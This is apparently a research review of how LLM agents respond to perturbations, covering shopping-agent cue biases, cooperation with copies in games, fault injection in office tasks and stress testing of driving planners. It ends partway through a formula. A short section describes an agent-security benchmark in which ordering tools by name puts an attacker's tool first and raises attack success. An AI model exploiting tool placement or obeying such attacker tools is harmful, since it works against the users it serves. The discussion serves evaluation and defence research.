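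The researchers also manipulated the cues directly, and most cues had a larger effect when ratings and prices gave the agent no basis for choosing. A reference to Wirecutter, a product-review site, had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". The researchers had no neutral sentence as a control, and any added sentence might draw attention to a product. Extra text alone can't explain the results, though, because the two negative cues made agents less likely to choose the product.

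Cherep and colleagues call these responses biases, which seems too strong for some of the cues. Free shipping saves the user money, and a recommendation from a respected reviewer is a reason to buy if it is true. The researchers checked whether the offer of a free second item had more influence for products where a second one is useful. With ratings and prices equal, the offer's average effect was 58 points for goods such as cheese and deodorant and 49 points for durable goods such as projectors and mirrors. An agent that considered what a person would do with a second projector would presumably show a bigger gap.

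The effect of viewing order is easier to judge because order contains no information about quality. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it viewed first in about 95% of trials, which explains why nothing else affected its choices. When ratings were equal, 12 of the other 16 models were significantly more likely to pick the product they viewed second. The first product viewed was always in the right-hand tab, so these effects could come from tab position as well as viewing order. Either way, an agent that switches products because the tabs have switched is not following a stable preference between the products, though this matters little to the user if they are equally good.

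### Ranking or weighing

Llama 4 Maverick's price effect rose from 30.2 to 93.2 points once ratings matched. The price effect rose by at least 17 points in 12 of the 17 models and fell only in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Cherep and colleagues see this as a sign that the agent follows a ranked rule, comparing ratings first and considering price only if ratings don't determine the choice. Cues would come after price, which is consistent with their greater influence in the third version.

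An agent that weighs price against rating could produce the same jump. For example, it might value each percentage point of rating at 50 cents. It would then buy a toothpaste that is rated six points higher and costs a dollar more, because six points are worth three dollars to it. If the ratings were equal, it would buy the cheaper one. Across many such pairs, price would seem to matter little when ratings differ and to determine the choice when they match, even though the agent always made the same tradeoff.

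To tell the two agents apart, researchers would have to offer a choice between a much cheaper toothpaste and one with a slightly higher rating. The weighing agent would choose the cheaper one once the saving exceeded three dollars, but the ranking agent never would. In another experiment, the researchers varied the size of the gaps and found that larger ones had little additional effect once a product was clearly cheaper. But they varied price with ratings roughly constant, and ratings with prices comparable, so the experiment could not distinguish the two agents.

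The change of products is also a confound. In the first version, the researchers sorted each category by price and paired neighbouring products. To find products with equal ratings, they searched up to ten places along the list, so the price gaps may have been wider. If some of the original pairs differed by only a few cents, choosing pairs with clearer differences could alone have increased the price effect. ABxLab could remove this confound by rewriting the ratings of the original pairs, just as it rewrote the prices.

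Under a strict ranking, the rating effect in the first version would also have been close to 100 points, but Maverick's was 64.7. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the agents' written reasoning. The factors it identified roughly matched the measured effects, but the full ranking was hard to see in the reasoning. Many of these agents can reasonably be described as loosely prioritizing ratings, though the data don't establish much more than that.

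### When the user states a preference

An agent told only to buy the best product has to decide what "best" means. In another experiment with six models, the researchers added a sentence about the user. One version was "The user is on a tight budget", and another described the user as willing to pay more for a better product. Similar sentences raised or lowered the importance of ratings and expert recommendations.

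The agents treated these sentences almost as rules. When the user distrusted experts, expert recommendations had almost no effect. When the user valued expert opinion highly, the agents almost always bought the recommended product and mostly ignored price and rating. Cherep and colleagues compare the profiles to switches that reorganise the agent's priorities.

It is less clear that the agents were wrong to do this. A user who mentions only one thing has given the agent a reason to put it first, and "a tight budget" does not specify how much quality the user would give up to save a dollar. The researchers could test for excessive obedience by adding an amount, such as "would pay up to five dollars more for a clearly better product", and checking whether the agent's choices change at that amount.

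### The human comparison

The average size of the four effects in the first version (order, rating, price and cues) was smaller for people than for every model. It was about 7 points for people, 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the human data, only the cue effect, at 9.9 points, was statistically significant. The price effect was nearly as large, at 9.4 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

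Averaging may make people look less decisive than they are. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average price effect would be zero, even though price determined every choice. GPT-5's figures come from 1,500 choices by one model, while the human figures combine the choices of 30 people with different tastes. Comparing each model with each participant would be fairer, though 50 choices per person would give only rough estimates.

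The researchers also reduced the models' randomness by setting the temperature to 0.1 wherever they could, which can make a slight preference look like a firm rule. This can't fully explain the large effects, because OpenAI's reasoning models ran at a temperature of 1 and some of them still showed very large effects.

Cherep and colleagues add that field studies of people usually find modest effects. On the furniture site Wayfair, for example, an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. They acknowledge that such figures are not directly comparable with their own. A person choosing between two nearly identical products may also care little which one they get.

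### Eight products on one page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, avoided the main weakness of the first ABxLab version by randomly changing the prices and ratings of the same products. Their agents saw a screenshot of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 such pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and which products had badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

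They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. Each product j gets a score U, which adds up the contributions of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, along with a constant for the product itself. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. A badge that adds β to the score multiplies the product's odds by exp(β). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, β for "Overall Pick" was 1.897, which multiplies the odds by 6.7. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge changes them to 6.7 to 9, or a chance of 42.6%.

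| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Allouah and colleagues found effects in the same directions as those in ABxLab, but their price effects look less extreme. A 1% price increase lowered demand for a product with a small market share by 1.6% to 2.2%, which they describe as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. A choice between two similar products probably exaggerates small preferences, because the agent has little else to base its decision on.

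Telling the agents to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but position still had some influence. Telling them only to ignore position had little effect.

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was near the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. The researchers then replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data. Position still mattered, so the effect doesn't depend on how the models process images. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preferred row changed from the bottom to the top.

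Allouah and colleagues write that shopping has "no single 'right' product", and they present their results as behaviour profiles instead of a leaderboard. They also built a few tests with a right answer, in which the listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating, so choosing any other listing was an error. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest listing in about 9% of trials when the price difference was very small, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated listing in 28.7% of trials when its advantage was 0.1 stars. Errors fell as the gaps grew, which suggests that the size of a difference matters at least until the agent has noticed it.

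The findings on badges, price and ratings seem to hold for newer models. In a later poster covering Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions but do not give their sizes. In a revised version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues describe agents that concentrate demand on a few products but have unstable preferences.

On the ABxLab project page, Cherep and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up on product images. An image-editing model repeatedly proposed plausible changes to a picture, and the researchers found edits that made models more likely to choose the product. The edits also influenced people, so sensitivity to presentation is not unique to agents.

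### Cooperating with a correlated stranger

Games between agents raise a similar problem, because theorists disagree about the right choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect when they play such games only once.

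An agent may have a reason to cooperate if its opponent is a copy of itself. Two copies with the same instructions will probably make the same choice, so the likely outcomes are 2 points each or 1 point each. Studies such as *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) have examined whether models play differently when told they are playing against themselves. But that information changes both who the opponent is and how closely its decision will match the agent's own.

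In the 2026 workshop paper *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel varied identity and correlation independently in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. This helps distinguish an agent that cares only about identity, and so cooperates with copies of itself, from one that cares only about correlation, and so cooperates with anyone who will decide as it does.

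| Opponent | Agent that cares about identity | Agent that cares about correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy that will decide the same way | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Copy that decides independently | Cooperates | Defects |
| Stranger that will decide the same way | Defects | Cooperates |
| Stranger that decides independently | Defects | Defects |

These agents differ only in the two middle rows, since both cooperate in one of the outer rows and defect in the other. Za and colleagues found that a correlated stranger elicited as much cooperation as a correlated copy. They conclude that the apparent effect of self-recognition came from the expectation that the other player would make the same choice.

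If an agent always cooperates with strangers whose decisions are correlated with its own, it can't cooperate more often with copies, and this ceiling effect could hide a preference for copies. Independent opponents then provide the better test, since an agent that cares about identity should still cooperate more with an independent copy than with an independent stranger. However, the agent may not believe that an exact copy with the same instructions would decide independently.

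Whether cooperating with a correlated stranger is a success or a mistake depends on the theory of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause the opponent's, so it should defect even against a copy of itself. Under evidential decision theory, it should consider what its choice indicates about the opponent, which can make cooperation the better option. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, so the result only describes how these models play. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational shifted different models' choices in opposite directions, perhaps because the models interpret rationality differently.

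### Degrees of similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, replaced the yes-or-no correlation with a similarity score. They told nine models that the other player's decision-making was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% similar to their own. The score at which an agent should start to cooperate depends on how it interprets the percentage.

Suppose the agent treats the score as the probability p that the other player will make the same choice, and expects the other player to defect otherwise. Cooperating then earns 2p points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when p exceeds 50%. If the agent instead expects the other player to make the opposite choice otherwise, defecting earns p + 3(1 − p) on average, and cooperation is better only when p exceeds 75%. In their written reasoning, most models that made such a calculation used the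 first assumption, and a few used the second.

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80% but never at higher scores. GPT-4o, an older model, chose fairly randomly at every score. Each rate comes from only ten responses, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

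The researchers also changed the rewards. If each player receives 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation is worth 5 points and mutual defection still 1. The first calculation then gives a threshold of 20%, because 5p exceeds 1 only above that score. With 7 extra points, the threshold is about 11%. Three of the five models in this experiment switched to almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%, close to these predictions. Few probes of closed-box agents produce an equation like this one, which can predict responses to new conditions.

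Other results suggest that the word "similar" itself influenced the models' choices. Three models cooperated to some extent even when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated less when the prompt described how the players differed instead of what they had in common. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as noise. Even those two cooperated in about 25% and 67% of trials, respectively, when the meaningless score was 100%.

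A score based on random numbers does not predict how the other player will decide. Agents that respond to it may be reacting to a familiar argument for cooperation without checking whether its premise holds. Za and colleagues' correlated stranger could have prompted cooperation in the same way, so their result is stronger evidence that identity is not the cause than that agents reason carefully about correlation. A useful control would describe both a copy and a stranger as resembling the agent in some irrelevant way, such as having a name of the same length, and check whether cooperation rises.

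Za and colleagues also tried to predict behaviour in scenarios they had not used for fitting. After calibration on five to ten scenarios, their method reached an R² of 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best. The average means that it accounted for about half of the variation in a model's choices. The calibration may not hold for newer models, because *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between generations of models as well as between providers.

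## Corrupting one source of information at a time

The shopping and game experiments changed facts chosen to answer a particular question. Agents at work meet more varied faults. A user may leave out a detail, a policy document may be out of date, or a tool may no longer match its description. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) put one such fault into each run of a realistic office task to find out which faults do the most damage. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) had already tested agents with faulty user instructions and tool results.

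### Four sources and three kinds of fault

The researchers altered the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. In each case they removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or put in something false. This gives twelve combinations, which they illustrate with a programming task:

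| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | No time limit for stored data | An old request to deploy the program | Wrong branch of the code |
| Procedures | No mention of a required approval | An obsolete review process beside the current one | Merge first, then test |
| Carried-over context | No record of the earlier error | Discussion of another project | A setting credited to the wrong module |
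| Tool descriptions | A required argument hidden | Several names for one operation | A misspelled function name |

Two benchmarks supplied 25 tasks each. APEX-Agents has jobs from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and awards partial credit. Toolathlon has jobs that involve several software applications, and grades each job pass or fail. Ten models, all run in the same harness, each attempted every task once as written and once with each of the twelve faults.

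### One task from edit to score

In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the acquiring company. The company's shares trade at 17.1 times its earnings, and it is buying a business with earnings of $466 million for 4.5 times that amount. If investors value the new earnings at the same multiple as the company's existing earnings, the gain is (17.1 − 4.5) × $466 million, or $5,871.6 million.

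To make the faulty version, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) first picks a source and a kind of fault that suit the task. Here the fault is missing context. APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversation, so a model writes one to fit the request, including a rough plan for the calculation, and then deletes the number 17.1 from the plan.

The researchers next make sure that the agent can still succeed. The correct answer stays the same, and a simulated user supplies the missing figure if the agent asks for it. The agent could also find the figure in the slides provided, where it appears twice. A second language model then checks that the edit changed only one source, that the goal and correct answer are the same, that the agent can still reach the answer, and that the task still runs. If an edit fails any check, the first model writes another.

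Finally, the benchmark's own grader scores the clean run and the faulty run. In the faulty run, the agent searched the slides only for the earnings figure. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, the price of the business rather than the value gained. The request included an instruction to hold the acquirer's multiples constant, a hint that the agent needed such a multiple, but the agent dismissed the instruction as irrelevant.

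Xu and colleagues write that any difference within a pair is due to the altered source, which is too strong a claim for this example. Each task has a single clean run, which does not seem to include the invented conversation, so the runs may differ in whether they include a conversation as well as in the missing figure. A third run with the complete conversation would separate the effects of these two differences.

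### Ten models, two benchmarks

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when given faulty information. The Lockbox simulation, where false reports helped GPT-4o, is therefore a poor guide to how such information affects ordinary office work.

| Model | APEX clean | APEX faulty | Loss | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon faulty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
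| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
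| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

The losses are percentages of the clean score, and by that measure Toolathlon looks harder hit. In points, the average score fell more on APEX-Agents (15.3) than on Toolathlon (6.6). The last row gives the percentage fall in the average score. Averaging the ten models' individual percentage losses instead gives 21.6% on APEX-Agents and 29.9% on Toolathlon.

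Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much when its information was corrupted. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. A model's rank on one benchmark also did little to predict its rank on the other.

Some of these contrasts may be due to luck, because each model ran each task only once in each condition. A clean score is the average of 25 runs and could easily be several points too high or too low, which would inflate or shrink the measured loss. On APEX-Agents, the model with the highest clean score had the largest loss and the model with the lowest had the smallest, as one would expect if luck played a part. Luck can't account for a fall of 41 points, but Kimi-K3's apparent immunity is much less certain. GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 34.0 also doesn't fit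 the described design, because 25 tasks that are each passed or failed once can only produce a multiple of 4.

The 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks used here are those for which all thirteen runs finished within the computing budget. The sample is therefore not random and may over-represent shorter tasks.

The most harmful fault depended on the benchmark. For the five models with separate scores for every combination, scores on APEX-Agents fell most from faults in the procedures and from redundant information, although several combinations were nearly as bad as the worst. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request lowered scores far more than any other fault. A team that tested its agent only on Toolathlon might focus on getting it to ask for missing details and overlook the effect of redundant information in the procedures.

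Xu and colleagues also conclude that where a fault occurs matters more than what kind of fault it is. They checked whether pairs of faults hurt the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for faults in the same source, 0.37 for faults of the same kind, and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two figures runs from 0.00 to 0.15, so the evidence is slight.

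### Expensive successes and unnoticed faults

Faults can also make successful runs use more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average with faulty information than with clean information. The median hardly changed, because a few very long runs, in which the agent kept repeating itself, raised the average. An operator who budgets for the typical run would therefore underestimate total token use. Across all runs, including failed ones, successes per million tokens fell by 44%.

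To see how faults lead to failure, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had passed without the fault. In 27, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The agent never raised the possibility that its instructions, context or tools had been tampered with. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the answer.

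These runs are a poor basis for estimating how often agents notice faults, because all 30 failed. An agent that noticed a fault and worked around it would have passed, so its run would not be in this set. Some of the failures may also be due to chance and would have occurred in a second clean run.

The audit also explains little of the model's loss on APEX-Agents. The average score there fell by 41 points across 300 runs, equivalent to losing 123 fully successful runs, but only ten of the audited failures come from that benchmark. Most of the loss must come from partial credit or from runs that the audit did not count as failures.

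### Comparing unlike edits

AgentPerturb found that redundant information did the most damage on APEX-Agents, but this result is hard to interpret because the edits differed so much in size. AgentPerturb instructs its editing model to add at least 300 words of redundant text to requests and procedures, while an incorrect edit may change only the capitalisation of a tool's name. If the redundant edits had been one sentence long, the ranking of edit types by damage might have been different.

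The amount of text altered is not a good measure of severity either. With Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. In one rewritten description, a file reader supposedly worked only on certain file types. Xu and colleagues suggest that such an edit does more harm because the tool still works and produces no error to alert the agent. That is plausible, but each group had only 19 tasks, so the drops are net losses of four tasks and one task.

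*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tried to compare different edits on a common scale. Zhang and Guo gave ten models questions in arithmetic, competition mathematics and general knowledge, and edited the questions in five ways without changing the correct answer. Two of the edits, paraphrases and synonyms, change the words that carry the meaning. The others change the presentation by reordering sentences, altering the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence. For each edit, they measured the share of questions on which a model's answer differed from its answer to the original.

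Zhang and Guo measure severity mainly by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. The averages ranged from 0.078 for layout changes to 0.480 for paraphrases and 0.485 for inserted sentences, so an apparent effect of the type of edit could be due to its size. They therefore sorted the edited questions into ten groups by edit distance, separately for each combination of model, benchmark and prompting method, and kept equal numbers of meaning-bearing and presentation edits from each group.

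After this matching, meaning-bearing edits changed the answer more often by 19.69 percentage points on average, and the gap was positive in 64 of 68 combinations. The gap was 18.90 points before matching. Three other measures of severity, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and change in length, gave gaps between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

The headline figure is much less reliable than this agreement suggests. The gap was 11.10 points over the 48 combinations without Qwen models, which implies about 40 points for the 20 with them. Small Qwen models also wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they preserved the question. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the question ought to change the answer. The presentation edits were less likely to change the question because simple code made them and preserved every number.

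Several of Zhang and Guo's further tests failed:

- When a second model rejudged 1,486 decisions, its agreement with the first was only moderate (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations.
- Edits by a model from another family produced a quite different ranking of the combinations, with a correlation of 0.34.
- The model's accuracy, the prompting method and the type of task did not significantly predict the size of the gap, and none of three comparisons between types of question within a benchmark found a difference.
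- On an eleventh model, which the researchers had set aside, the gap averaged about 1 point where they expected a clear effect.

An earlier version of the paper, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, also reports that the result was no longer statistically significant under stricter assumptions about how the combinations are related. This matters because six combinations that share a model do not provide independent evidence.

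Matching two edits exactly on edit distance would equalise only the number of changed characters. Replacing "at least" with "no less than" changes more characters than replacing 4 with 9, but only the second edit changes the problem. How much an edit should matter to an agent depends on the task, so it can't be measured from the text alone.

Researchers can vary the amount of each perturbation and plot how the response grows. They could then use the curves to compare how much of each perturbation it takes to produce the same effect. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) plots such curves for language models that repeatedly process their own output. It inserts different lengths of neutral or random text into one of two runs that are otherwise set up the same way.

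Testing one fault at a time also leaves out combinations of faults. In the acquisition task, the agent can recover a figure missing from the conversation by looking in the slides, and it could recover one missing from the slides by looking in the conversation. If both lack the figure, the agent can only ask for it. Adding the losses from the two separate faults would not predict the loss when both occur together.

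*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested agents with several factors changed together and with one changed at a time, in a grid game where the agent collects keys and finds an exit. The main experiment combined misread tiles, failed moves, shifting rules and changes to the agent's own abilities. Some of these are linked by design, since moves fail more often when the agent is low on energy. Four of the five models won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on grid size. The main experiment used 50 games per grid size, but the follow-up tests of single factors used only five per setting, too few to measure how much each factor added to the difficulty.

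### Changes that should make no difference

For all of these experiments, researchers need to know how much the results would have varied without a meaningful change. Rerunning the clean task partly answers this. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) add a stricter control by changing a detail that carries no information about what the experiment is testing. They call such details content-free state.

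The main example is a benchmark with 400 cases, each of which records whether an attack on the agent succeeded. The benchmark's software stores the names of the agent's tools in an unordered collection, and a number called the hash seed determines their order. The agent may therefore see the attacker's tool at the top or bottom of the list.

Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with the same seed, and all 400 results were identical. When they changed only the seed, 59 results changed. A researcher who relied only on the same-seed repeat would have concluded that the results contained no noise.

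Now suppose the researcher adds a defence and finds that attacks succeed 4.5 percentage points less often. With a different seed, the reduction is 1.8 points. Changing the seed altered 59 results without the defence and 44 with it. Each altered result moves a success rate by 1/400, so a change of seed could move the difference between the two rates by at most

(59 + 44) / 400 = 25.8 percentage points

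Bounite and Iklassov attribute an effect to the defence only if it exceeds this margin at both seeds, and the effects of 4.5 and 1.8 do not meet this criterion.

The margin is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes every altered result counts against the claim. In practice, most of the changes cancelled out, and the attack rate varied by only 5.0 points over five seeds. But when the researchers sorted the tools alphabetically instead of in reverse, 84 of the 93 altered results changed in the same direction and the attack rate rose by 18.8 points. The attackers' tools all had names beginning with capital letters, which the sorting placed first.

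To detect smaller effects, the researchers give every run its own random tool order and average over several runs. With six defended and six undefended runs, there are 924 ways to divide the twelve into two groups of six. If the defence makes no difference, each division is equally likely to show the largest difference, so the probability that the real one does is 2/924, or about 0.2%, counting differences in either direction. A test that used such averages, and that the researchers had fixed in advance, confirmed that the same defence lowers the attack rate by an estimated 4.8 points, so the wide margin did not mean that the defence had no effect.

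AgentPerturb could include a condition that only shuffles the list of tools. If shuffling lowered a model's score by ten points, a twelve-point loss from a false tool description would be weak evidence that the false content mattered. Repeating the clean runs would also help, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, accessed through their commercial services, gave different results in identical runs on 13.8% and 8.1% of the security cases.

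What counts as content-free depends on the claim. If an attacker can choose where its tool appears in the list, the order is part of the attack, and averaging results over different orders would hide the danger.

When a perturbation adds text, the matching control adds irrelevant text of the same length. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) reminded a simulated investor of its instructions at every step. In a control condition, it replaced each reminder with a legal notice of the same length. The investor behaved much as it did with no reminder when given the notice, while the real instructions changed its behaviour about ten times as much. The reminder's effect must therefore have come from its content.

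Such a control can also show that length explains part of an effect. When Gumaan compared error messages with short neutral ones, the meaning of the error had only a small effect. After he padded the neutral messages to the same length, that effect fell from 2.84 to 2.43 on a logarithmic scale. He attributes most of the original effect to position, but judging by these figures, position accounts for about a seventh of it.

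Researchers can also replace the agent instead of the text. In *Alpha* (2026), a robot arm attempted the same 75 episodes under a language model and under a fixed script. The script succeeded in 48 and the model in 33. The whole difference came from 15 episodes in which the researchers corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60, which included all those with physical or sensor faults, the model and the script succeeded and failed on the same episodes. *Alpha* concludes that the model has no reasoning deficit under physical faults. A more cautious reading is that a script could make every decision those episodes required as well as the model could.

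### Searching for a bad observation

AgentPerturb applies the same twelve faults to every task, whatever the earlier results. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues instead used an adaptive search, choosing each test based on earlier results, to find observations that make a language model drive badly. Researchers had already used their method, adaptive stress testing, to look for failures in self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

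The model drives a simulated car on a highway. It reads a description of the positions, speeds, accelerations and lanes of the cars and then chooses to merge left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The search can remove any of the four kinds of information, as long as one remains, which leaves 15 combinations. It can also add noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples from the prompt, and tell the model to drive either cautiously or aggressively. Together these give 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 240, settings. The search then works as follows:

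1. The researchers freeze the traffic at one moment, so that only the description can change.
2. The search program makes one change, such as removing the speeds.
3. The model chooses an action five times under the new setting.
4. The program scores how undesirable the five answers are and stores them.
5. The change earns a reward equal to the rise in this score since the previous setting.
6. The program makes another change or starts a new sequence. It favours changes that have earned high rewards but still tries some that it has neglected.

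The rewards in a sequence add up to the score of its last setting, so the program searches for the combination of changes with the worst result. It chooses each change using Monte Carlo tree search, which gets its name because the possible sequences branch like a tree.

What the search finds depends on the definition of "undesirable". One of the researchers' scores is entropy, which measures how evenly the five answers are spread over the possible actions:

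H = −Σ p·log(p) / log(5)

Here p is the share of answers in which the model chose a given action. Five identical answers score 0, five different ones score 1, and a split of three to two scores 0.42. A high score means the model is inconsistent, which may or may not be dangerous. A model that chooses to accelerate into another car all five times still has an entropy of 0. To find such cases, Chakraborty and colleagues also use another score, based on the simulator's own reward for driving fast without crashing. This score requires a way to value each action, which is often unavailable outside a simulator.

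The search covered 20 traffic scenes and three small open-weight models. In a nearly complete search with entropy as the score, Llama gave at least three different answers in 61% of settings, Dolphin in 53% and Qwen in 24%. In a shallow search of about 60 settings, the figures were 61%, 51% and 27%.

Chakraborty and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that a partial search can characterise a model almost as well as a full one. But a search that concentrated on bad settings should have found a clearly higher share of them, so by this count the shallow search did about as well as picking settings at random. With only 240 settings, there was little to gain from searching cleverly. The method should be more useful when there are millions of possible settings.

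### Failures found are not failure rates

The percentages above give every setting equal weight, but some sensor failures are more likely than others. The search treats the removal of each kind of information as equally acceptable, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that researchers could penalise changes that are unlikely to occur. To estimate how often the model would fail on the road, one has to multiply the failure rate in each setting by how often that setting occurs and add the results.

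Suppose the lane information is missing 1% of the time, and the model makes a dangerous choice in 60% of those cases, compared with 1% when everything works. The overall rate is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.6%. A search would report the setting with the 60% rate. That helps an engineer repair the fault, but it greatly overstates the danger on an ordinary drive. AgentPerturb's average losses also don't estimate the losses to expect in ordinary use, because they count the twelve faults equally, even though some occur more often than others in a real workplace.

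A search also tends to exaggerate the failures it finds. If the model makes a dangerous choice 20% of the time in all 240 settings, and each setting gets five answers, about 14 settings would produce three or more dangerous choices by chance, and a search would select those. The program stores the first five answers and reuses them whenever it returns to a setting, so returning doesn't correct the error. Researchers should therefore retest the worst settings with fresh answers before reporting a rate for them. A search that finds no failures also doesn't show that the model is safe, since it may have missed a setting where the model makes dangerous choices.

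A single confirmed failure is enough to establish some claims about a model. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searches for new sets of names that make even strong language models fail at planning problems. A conventional planning program gives the same solution whatever names are used. If a model solves a problem under one set of names but repeatedly fails under another, it can't be relying on the structure of the problem alone, even if the second set is very unusual.

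## How many changes it takes to show that an input is used

A single confirmed failure can show that a model depends on something it should ignore, such as the names in a planning problem. Showing that a model uses what it should use is harder. If a researcher changes one input and the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring that input, or it may be ignoring everything and always giving the same answer. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) works out how many changes it takes to distinguish such cases, and how well a model could score without using the input.

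### Measuring a falling droplet

They chose a measurement instead of an agent task, so that arithmetic fixes the correct response to every change. A vision-language model, which accepts images and video as well as text, watches a droplet fall past a printed ruler and reports its speed. The speed depends on three inputs:

speed = pixels moved per frame × millimetres per pixel × frames per second

Suppose the droplet moves 20 pixels per frame, each pixel covers 0.05 mm, and the camera takes 1,000 frames per second. The speed is then 1,000 mm per second, or 1 m/s. The researchers can change the inputs in three ways:

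- They relabel the ruler so that its marks stand for twice the length. This doubles the millimetres per pixel, so the reported speed should rise to 2 m/s.
- They enlarge the whole frame to twice its size. The droplet now moves 40 pixels, but the ruler has grown too and each pixel covers only 0.025 mm, so the reported speed should stay at 1 m/s.
- They tell the model that the frame rate is twice as high, so the reported speed should rise to 2 m/s.

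The response ratio is the model's answer after the change divided by its answer before. Calculating it doesn't require the droplet's true speed.

The theory covers models that follow a log-linear policy, which means that the reported speed has the form

κ · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂ · f^θ₃

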